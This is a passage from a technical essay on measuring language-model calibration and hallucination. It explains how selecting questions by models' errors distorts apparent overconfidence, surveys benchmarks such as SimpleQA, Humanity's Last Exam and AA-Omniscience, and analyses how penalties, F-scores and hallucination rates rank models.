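Choosing questions by a model's errors leaves its calibration on fresh answers intact, however, if answers vary independently from run to run and the model's confidence on each question equals its success rate. Suppose the success rates in a large pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The evaluator asks each question four times and keeps it if at least one answer is wrong. A question with success rate *p* stays in with probability 1 − *p*⁴, so the filter keeps 80% of the pool. The mean success rate falls from 0.50 to (1/2 − 1/6)/(4/5), or about 0.42. The model's average confidence falls by the same amount, since most of the discarded questions were ones it was confident about. When the model answers the remaining questions again, it is still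 right 70% of the time on those it rates at 70%.

If the evaluator instead measured calibration on the answers used for filtering, the model would look about four points overconfident, because every remaining question has at least one error among its four answers and only 37.5% of those answers are right. If the filter requires all four answers to be wrong, the model's average confidence on the remaining questions is 17%, which matches its accuracy on fresh answers, but none of the answers used for filtering are right.

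### What determines the size of the distortion

Most models fall between these extremes, and a short formula covers the whole range. Suppose the evaluator asks each question once and keeps it if the answer is wrong. Take all the questions on which the model states confidence *c*, and assume that it is right on a share *c* of them before the filter. On fresh answers to the questions that remain, its accuracy is

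*c* − *v*/(1 − *c*)

where *v* is the variance of the success rates within that group. The table applies this to a model that states 80%.

| Success rates of the questions rated at 80% | Accuracy on fresh answers after the filter | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0.8 | 80% | 0 points |
| Standard deviation of 0.2 | 60% | 20 points |
| Standard deviation of 0.3 | 35% | 45 points |
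| All either 0 or 1 | 0% | 80 points |

The distortion is large when a model gives the same confidence to questions with very different success rates. Real models are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. In the 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, 60% of the questions were either HighlyKnown or Unknown to the model. If a model states 80% or 90% on most questions, its confidence can't closely track such differences in success rate.

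Selecting boundary questions by success rate can have the same effect. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated over the full set. If the evaluator keeps only the 20 boundary questions, the model's expected accuracy falls to 50% and it looks overconfident by 30 points. The model does overrate its chances on those 20 questions, but the result doesn't show that it is overconfident in general.

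### How SimpleQA's writers selected questions

Each SimpleQA writer read answers from four OpenAI models and marked them as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the writer had to start a new question. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let slightly easier questions through and made the set more useful for testing small models.

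The table shows some of the results from 2024, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 |

The researchers tested the calibration of four OpenAI models in two ways. First, they asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. Second, they asked each question 100 times, as described earlier. For o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right.

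The filter may account for part of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The size of that part depends on how many drafts the writers discarded. If they discarded one draft for each one they kept, and GPT-4o would have answered all the discarded ones correctly, its accuracy on the full set of drafts would have been 69%, compared with 38% on the questions they kept.

But the filter probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. Both tests used the same questions, and o1-preview's stated confidence was too high even though the frequency of its answers about matched their accuracy. A filter that made the model look overconfident on one measure should have pushed the other in the same direction.

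### Stricter filters

*SimpleQA Verified* selected for difficulty at several stages. When choosing among questions that shared a source, it picked at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. If there were none, it picked any question at random. It applied the same preference when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics and answer types.

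Finally, they cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by discarding questions that the leading models all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. The model attempted 99% of the questions, so its F1 score nearly equals its accuracy. The drop therefore implies that it had answered about 71 of the 73 discarded questions correctly.

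This last step probably distorted measured calibration only slightly. If a model was confident and right on nearly all of the 73 questions, removing them only gives the remaining questions more weight. For example, an average overconfidence of 30 points would become 32. The earlier preference for questions that three models had failed could distort calibration more, because it favours confident errors over right answers given with the same confidence.

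*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) used a harsher filter. Its organisers accepted each of its 2,500 questions, drawn from dozens of academic fields, only after leading models had failed to answer it. When they later tested models on the finished set, accuracy was low but not zero. They attributed the correct answers to chance and kept the questions. That was a sound choice, because removing them would have selected a second time for questions on which models had been unlucky.

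Models also scored very badly on calibration. The exam measures this by root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence group before averaging, so large gaps count for more. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had errors above 70%. A model that is right on 5% of the questions and states 80% confidence on all of them has an error of 75%, regardless of its calibration on unfiltered questions. However, a model whose confidence reflected the difficulty of these questions would have stated about 5%. The high errors show that the models' confidence didn't reflect this difficulty, but they don't show how often the models would be overconfident on other questions.

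Kalai and colleagues also warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has a calibration error of 0, even though it makes up every answer, while one that always answers correctly with the same stated confidence has an error of 100%.

Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also increases the share of faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes the filter. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and a model gets 90% of the sound ones right. The filter keeps the 30 faulty questions and 97 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 24%. A model that confidently gives the true answer to those 30 will look badly overconfident on them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam and compared eight models on the original and revised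 versions, with five answers per question. A comparison like this can separate the effect of faulty questions from that of real errors.

### Whether the distortion carries over to other models

Filtering questions by one model's errors can distort another model's measured calibration if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each state 80% confidence on the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right and gives the same answers when asked again. The evaluator keeps the 20 that the first model missed. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, it gets about 16 of the 20 right and still looks calibrated. If it also missed 10 of them, it gets 50% right and looks overconfident by 30 points.

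The earlier formula still applies, but it uses the covariance between the two models' success rates instead of the variance of one model's rates, and it divides by the filtering model's error rate. The covariance covers only questions to which the second model gives the same confidence. A filter can therefore make a test harder for the second model without distorting that model's measured calibration, as long as the model lowers its confidence on the harder questions.

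Wei and colleagues used Claude models to check whether their filter had made SimpleQA hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o, so they concluded that the set was probably hard for leading models in general. The check shows that the difficulty wasn't limited to OpenAI's models, but it provides little evidence about calibration, partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions.

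The changes in score from SimpleQA to *SimpleQA Verified* suggest that a filter lowers scores most for the models used in it and their close relatives. GPT-4o, one of the three models in the filter, lost 3.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, successors to another, lost 4.4 and 4.0. Models less closely related to the three mostly held steady or gained: GPT-5 rose by 1.8 points, o3 by 1.9 and o4-mini by 2.9. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor was also in the filter, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The researchers also corrected answers and changed the mix of topics, so the filter isn't the only possible cause. These are changes in accuracy, and nobody has published the matching changes in calibration.

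### The earlier debate about people

Psychologists argued over the same problem decades before language models existed. In many experiments, people answered two-option general-knowledge questions, stated their confidence, and turned out to be overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that this was partly because of the questions.

In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues. Someone who has to say which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. Among large West German cities at the time, this cue gave the right answer in 91% of the pairs where only one city had a team. A person who relies on it and states 91% confidence is well calibrated over all such pairs. But quiz writers like questions where the obvious cue fails. They are more likely to ask whether New York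 or Rome is farther north, which nearly everyone gets wrong, than to ask about Berlin and Rome.

To test this, the researchers gave 80 German students two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. This is representative sampling, in which the researcher defines a population and draws from it at random.

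| Questions | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% |
| Randomly drawn city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% |

Overconfidence was 14 points on the selected questions and absent on the random ones. To check whether the topic was responsible, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city pairs that were as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions. The students were overconfident on these pairs too. This check resembles the worked example with stable answers, because the researchers chose the pairs by the students' own errors.

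Two more findings support the idea that people knew how such quizzes work. Warning students about overconfidence didn't reduce it. Yet when they estimated how many of the 50 selected questions they had answered correctly, they were off by only about one on average. They apparently expected a quiz to contain traps but couldn't tell which questions they were.

### When hard tests must show more overconfidence

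Critics replied that the random questions were easier. Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty (the hard-easy effect), so an easy set might show none for that reason alone. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) answered in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* with a review of 95 selected and 35 representative sets of questions. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the selected questions and 72% of the representative ones right. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the representative ones.

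On the hard sets alone, people in both groups got 65% right, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones. Selection therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on difficulty, although the comparison included only 12 representative sets and the studies differed in other ways.

The hard-easy effect may partly be a statistical artefact, because the same score is used to measure both how hard a test is and how overconfident the person taking it is. Suppose someone states 75% confidence on every question and has a 75% chance of getting each one right. On a 20-question test, they will often score 65% or 85% by luck. A score of 65% makes the test look hard and the person look overconfident by 10 points, while a score of 85% makes the test look easy and the person look underconfident by 10 points.

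Juslin and colleagues corrected for this by measuring difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. They also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale, where random errors in stating confidence can go in only one direction. Before these corrections, overconfidence in data from their own laboratory fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. With both corrections, it fell by 0.20 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

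Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect must appear. If *d* is the share of right answers on a test and *f* is average confidence, overconfidence is *f* − *d*. Its covariance with accuracy across tests is

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

Harder tests show more overconfidence whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each extra point of accuracy. People who ignore the questions and state confidence at random meet this condition. So do people who are perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck changes their scores but not their confidence. Merkle concludes that we can't tell how good a judge is from whether the effect appears.

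The size of the overconfidence can still be informative. In Merkle's calculation, the questions for every test come from the same distribution, so the tests differ in difficulty only by chance. Chance moves the score by about 10 points with 20 questions per test, but by only about 1 point with 2,000. If a model is far more overconfident on one large set than on another, and the evaluator didn't choose either set by that model's errors, chance can't explain the difference.

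### Why random sampling can also mislead

Representative samples may fairly represent calibration but still overstate resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat, in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), points out that a random sample contains mostly questions on which the cues people usually rely on lead them to the right answer. Confidence could then track accuracy simply because the answer that feels right usually is right.

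Koriat compiled 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predicting other people's choices, and split the questions into those that people tended to get right and those that misled them. People were more confident in their right answers on the first kind of question, and in their wrong answers on the misleading kind. Most of the experiments sorted questions by the participants' own errors, which guarantees low accuracy on the misleading questions but doesn't by itself make people more confident in the wrong answers. Five experiments sorted the questions in advance and found the same pattern.

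Koriat attributes confidence to how consistently the available cues favour an answer, whether or not it is true. Stable errors in language models look similar, since they often come with high confidence. A random sample may contain too few questions that produce confident errors to show the problem. Koriat therefore argues for sampling questions across the whole range of accuracy, from those nobody gets right to those everybody does.

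A random sample shows how far a user can trust the model's stated confidence on the population of questions it came from, while a sample across the whole range shows where that confidence fails. An evaluator who uses the second kind shouldn't report the average overconfidence on that sample as a property of the model, because it depends on how many misleading questions the sample contains.

### Overconfidence without selection by errors

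If selection fully explained models' measured miscalibration, they would be calibrated on tests that nobody filtered by their errors. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built such a test, LifeEval, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. In a typical question, the model must estimate the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and the probability that its estimate is within five years of the truth. The researchers varied the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

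Official life tables give the exact probability that each estimate falls within the margin. The researchers used this probability as the model's accuracy, so luck couldn't make a test look hard and a model look overconfident at the same time. They set difficulty by calculating how often the best possible estimate would be right, without looking at any model's answers.

Eleven models answered about 800 questions each. When the margin of error was wider, their stated confidence rose, but by less than their chance of being right. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their estimates had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence, and the chance was 92.0%.

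Models marketed for reasoning differ greatly from ordinary chat models, but the averages don't show this. The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A value of 0 means confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a value of 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

| Models | Accuracy | Confidence | Expected calibration error | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
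|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automatic check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, or Claude Haiku 3, a chat model. On the responses with no sign of memorised values, overconfidence rose with difficulty by 0.18 for Sonnet and 0.99 for Haiku. Sonnet is also newer and more capable than Haiku, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The increase was 0.19 on the full test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers count as a chat model.

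Good calibration on LifeEval may not carry over to probes, because LifeEval doesn't test factual recall. A model that understands the task can infer from a LifeEval question that its answer is very unlikely to fall within a one-year margin. The wording of "Who designed this theatre?" gives no such indication of whether the model can answer correctly.

Michael and colleagues also used sets of factual questions compiled before these models existed. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions that the models answered closed-book, the 11 models averaged 92% confidence and 82% accuracy. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they averaged 91% confidence and 96% accuracy. Faulty labels may explain some of the gap on BoolQ. Even so, these models could be about ten points overconfident on factual questions that nobody had chosen based on the models' errors, and underconfident on easier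 ones.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and compared the results with published data on people who took quizzes of varying difficulty. The models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got 94.8% right in high-school biology and 35.0% in expert chemistry, yet its calibration error on the chemistry questions (48.5%) implies that it still stated about 83% confidence. That is only about 10 points below its confidence in high-school biology, although its accuracy was 60 points lower.

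The people in that comparison answered different questions, and the expert questions came from a set designed to be very hard, so the selection of questions may have contributed to the result. All three models date from 2024. The way the researchers asked for confidence also mattered. When they asked GPT-4o how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without having it answer them, its calibration error on expert chemistry fell to 16.1%. The German students had also judged their total score more accurately than their individual answers.

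*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found that a leading model was greatly overconfident about solving research problems in mathematics. The model chose 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved nine. The estimates still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. Nobody had selected the conjectures by the model's failures, although they were open only because mathematicians had failed to settle them. Predicting success in research is also a different task from judging a recalled fact.

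Selection can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident and an overconfident one look more so, but many models are overconfident even on unfiltered questions. A result from a filtered set alone can't show how much of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the filter.

### How to limit the distortion

**Selection by other models or prior estimates.** An evaluator who needs hard questions can choose them more safely by the errors of other developers' models than by those of the target model or its relatives. Estimates that need no model's answers, such as the popularity of the subject, are safer still, but they can also distort the result if they pick out traps. An evaluator who favours questions with one very tempting wrong answer repeats what the quiz writers did with New York and Rome.

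As with pilot data, the answers used to select the questions shouldn't count towards the result. The model should be scored on fresh answers, though this doesn't help with stable errors.

Before filtering, the evaluator can set aside a random sample of the pool for comparison and test the model on it in the same way. If the model is overconfident by 25 points on the filtered set and 4 points on the random one, most of the 25 points come from how the questions were chosen. The random set should contain a few hundred questions, since detecting a 10-point gap at a single confidence level takes about 100 answers.

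An evaluator who has already filtered the pool can draw the sample from the discarded questions instead. Suppose the filter kept 300 of 1,000 questions, and on these the model states an average confidence of 70% and gets 45% right. On a random sample of the 700 discarded questions, it states an average confidence of 80% and gets 85% right. Weighting the two results by group size gives an average confidence of 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 80% = 77% and an accuracy of 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 85% = 73% for the whole pool.

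A chart of overconfidence by difficulty is misleading if the evaluator measures both from the same answers. The evaluator can instead group questions by how often other models get them right, then use the target model's answers only to measure overconfidence within each group.

The evaluator should publish which models and versions they used to filter the questions, how many answers each model gave per question, the rule for keeping a question, and how many questions were removed. The number removed is easy to lose when writers discard drafts as they go, so the evaluator should have them save every draft, along with the model answers that led to each rejection.

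## Scoring answers and comparing models with different knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer, and the evaluator has to decide how to score each outcome. Plain accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Penalising wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, but the size of the penalty affects which model scores highest.

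### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is more than 0 when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when *p* is above a threshold *t* should set *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the average points from answering at four success rates.

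| Penalty *k* | Answering pays above | Success rate 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −7 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Wei and colleagues recommend a penalty of this kind and leave its size to the evaluator. The same formula gives the accuracy a model needs for a positive total score. With a penalty of 9, a model must correctly answer more than 90% of the questions it attempts. None of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 did so on SimpleQA.

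With a penalty of 1, a question with a success rate of 0.5 is worth 0 points on average whether the model answers or declines, so the score hardly depends on which questions the model answers in the middle of the boundary band. Suppose one model answers every question, while another predicts its success rate on each question exactly and answers only when that rate is above 0.5. If half the questions have a success rate of 0.02 and half have a rate of 0.98, the second model scores 48 points more per 100 questions. Its lead is 15 points if the rates are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and only 5 if they are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

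Answers at the boundary also add noise, because each one moves the total up or down by a point. If a model answers 200 questions with a success rate of 0.5, those answers contribute nothing on average, but their total is typically about 14 points above or below zero.

An evaluator can learn more from the same questions by scoring them at several penalties. If the model states its confidence, this takes only one run, because the evaluator can calculate the score at each threshold by treating every answer with confidence below it as a refusal. Wu and colleagues average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They first rescale the points so that a right answer always scores 1, a wrong one always scores −1, and a refusal scores 2*t* − 1, which leaves the break-even point at *t*. An answer given at confidence *c* then averages 2*c* − *c*² if it is right and −*c*² if it is wrong.

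Over a whole test, the score equals accuracy minus the Brier score. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help. But a model that knows more will still score higher, so an evaluator interested in judgement should report accuracy and the Brier score separately.

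### The flaw in the F-score

SimpleQA's main single-number measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* right answers, *w* wrong ones and *d* refusals, the F-score equals 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*w* + *d*).

How sure a model must be for a guess to raise its F-score depends on the score it already has. When a model answers a question it would have declined, the denominator grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The numerator grows by 2 if the answer is right, or by 2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of being right. Guessing therefore raises the F-score on average whenever *p* is more than half its current value. This threshold is lowest for the weakest models. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, it was 19%. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with spotting the problem,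 show only that guessing always helps when *p* is above 50%.

For example, a model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 500 has an F-score of 40%. If it then guesses on those 500 and gets 125 right and 375 wrong, its F-score rises to 42.5%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the guesses would instead lower its score from 10 points per 100 questions to −15.

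The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The last two columns of this table apply penalties of 1 and 9 to Wei and colleagues' 2024 results.

| Model | Right | F-score | Points per 100 questions, *k* = 1 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 44.8% | −5 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 38.4% | −23 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | −7 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 8.2% | −15 | −171 |
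| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and F-score, but scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.4 points. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than the other three real models because it declined 75% of the questions. A model that always declines scores highest under both penalties. That result is a reasonable guide to whether to rely on these models for such questions, but it doesn't show which of them has the most knowledge.

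### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer scores those models by a rule they were never given. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the prompt. In their version, Wu and colleagues tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. They also tell it that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

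This makes the test fairer and lets the evaluator ask the same questions at several thresholds. A model with good judgement should decline more questions as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 90%, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. Questions with success rates between 50% and 90% are informative here because the model should answer them at a threshold of 50% and decline them at 90%.

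However, a model may not adjust to the stated threshold. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, stating a random threshold each time and rewarding the model by the scoring rule for that threshold. Its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was still overconfident at 100%. The researchers had more success when the model stated its confidence and they applied the threshold afterwards. Larger models may follow such instructions better. Before relying on the method, an evaluator can run a few hundred questions at two thresholds to check whether the refusal rate changes.

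Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence shows whether the confidence figures are useful, while stating the threshold in the prompt shows whether the model acts on its uncertainty. A model could do well on one method and badly on the other.

### The three measures of AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1 for AA-Omniscience. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical threshold. A grader sorts the answers into four groups: *c* right, *h* partly right, *w* wrong and *d* declined. With *N* questions in total, the three measures are:

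- Accuracy = *c*/*N*
- Hallucination rate = *w*/(*h* + *w* + *d*), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right
- Omniscience Index = 100(*c* − *w*)/*N*, now called the net score, which runs from −100 to 100

Partly right answers neither gain nor lose points in the index. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). An answer of 25 counts as partly right and one of 28.0 as wrong. A model that is unsure of the decimal can therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by rounding.

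At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above 0. The table shows four of the 36. Any figure in it that Jackson and colleagues don't state in the text of their paper is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |
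| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 |

A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such models rare, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because its net score isn't among the top three.

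Any two of the three measures determine the third, which makes it possible to work out roughly what each model did.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Gemini leads because a wrong answer loses a full point. If the penalty were less than about 0.54 points, Fable would lead. Fable gives more right answers, so someone who checks every answer might prefer it, but someone who can't check would be better off with Gemini.

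### Why a knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* treats the hallucination rate as a serious weakness and compares it with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, and right on about 61% of those it clearly attempted.

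The high rate does show that GPT-5.5 seldom declined, but it is a poor basis for comparing models because each model has a different denominator. A strong model's denominator contains only a few questions, many of them at the edge of its knowledge, where it is hard to decide whether to decline, while a weak model's contains many questions it has no idea about, which are easier to decline.

Two hypothetical models with the same policy show how large the effect can be. Both always answer correctly when they know a fact well, decline when they don't know it at all, and answer with a success rate of 0.5 when they half know it.

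| | Known well | Half known | Unknown | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 500 | 400 | 100 | 700 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Weak model | 100 | 200 | 700 | 200 | 100 | 700 | 13% |

Both models treat each kind of question the same way, but the strong model's rate is five times as high. A model that knows almost nothing can get a rate near 0 by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, 1% on the original AA-Omniscience questions. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes that Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and the index but 15th on this measure.

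The moving denominator can even make a right answer lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index as two parts, accuracy weighted at 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate weighted at 5%. A model that gets 68% of the questions right, gets 22% wrong and declines 10% earns 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points from the two parts. If it correctly answers another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, accuracy contributes 6.90, but the hallucination rate rises from 69% to 71% because its denominator shrinks, and the total falls to 8.35. For a model with lower accuracy, the same change would usually raise the total.

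### Similar net scores from different behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows both problems on real models. Anthropic ran AA-Omniscience itself, on 41 topics and with three grades instead of four, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. The card gives the net scores and the shares of wrong answers, and most of the remaining figures can be calculated from them.

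| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0.53 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 30% | 18% | 0.21 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 27% | 27% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 35% | 16% | 0.14 | 69% |

Mythos 5 gave the fewest wrong answers but has the highest hallucination rate, because it declined so few questions that wrong answers make up most of what it didn't get right. Sonnet 5 gave more wrong answers and far fewer correct ones on the same questions, yet a reader who saw only the last column would choose it.

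Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 have nearly the same net score, but Opus answered about 8 more of every 100 questions. It got about 4.4 more right and 3.8 more wrong, which nearly cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. With a penalty of 3, Sonnet 5 would lead by about seven points per 100 questions, and with a penalty of 0.5, Opus would lead by between two and three. Anthropic says it had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, so the difference may not reflect a deliberate change in caution.

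Mythos 5.1 makes a similar trade relative to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its net score fell slightly, but within the error bars. If the two models know roughly the same facts, about half of the extra answers were right. A net score with a penalty of 1 can't show whether the extra answers were an improvement, so evaluators should also publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own penalty.

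### Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

When a model declines to answer, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Epoch AI, a research group that runs *SimpleQA Verified* on many models, found that this distorted its comparisons of accuracy. When Epoch AI asked the question alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference in their scores therefore reflected willingness to guess.

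Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. It chose this wording after testing nine instructions, as well as no instruction, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%, and it withdrew the old scores.

A test of self-knowledge needs two runs. In the first, the model must answer every question, guessing if necessary, which measures what it can recall. In the second, it may decline, and there is a stated penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model declines 400 of 1,000 questions in the second run, and got 50 of those 400 right in the first. That is 12.5%, so under a penalty of 1 it was right to decline most of them. If it had got 260 right, declining all 400 would have been much too cautious. These two cases would look the same in the second run alone.

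### One common set or a set for each model

Even with two runs, the hard questions differ from model to model. An evaluator can give every model the same questions or select a separate set for each model from its boundary band.

A common set of questions shows which model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones on that set. This helps someone choose a model for the kind of work the questions represent. It is less suited to comparing judgement, because a model that knows more has fewer questions where it is hard to decide whether to answer. The ranking also depends on the mix of subjects. In AA-Omniscience's launch results, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three developers, so adding questions on law or software could change the order. Jackson and colleagues sort models into types such as "lower knowledge and higher reliability", but warn that these types are relative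 to the models they tested and may not hold for questions of different difficulty.

With a fitted set, each model gets questions on which its own success rate is between, for example, 0.2 and 0.8. The evaluator can then compare how models handle partial knowledge when their chances of answering correctly are similar. Accuracy on such a set doesn't measure how much a model knows, because the evaluator fixed it by selecting the questions. If the answers in one model's set are mostly dates and those in another's are mostly people's names, a difference in confidence may also come from the type of answer. Quotas for topic and answer type reduce this problem, but they require a larger pool of questions and a separate pilot for every model.

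A compromise is to give all models the same large set of questions, sort the questions into bands by each model's own success rates, and report the results for each band. The success rates should come from separate runs in which the model has to guess. This imaginary example has 1,000 questions.

| Success rate when guessing | Strong model: questions | Declined | Weak model: questions | Declined |
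|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 150 | 70% | 600 | 60% |
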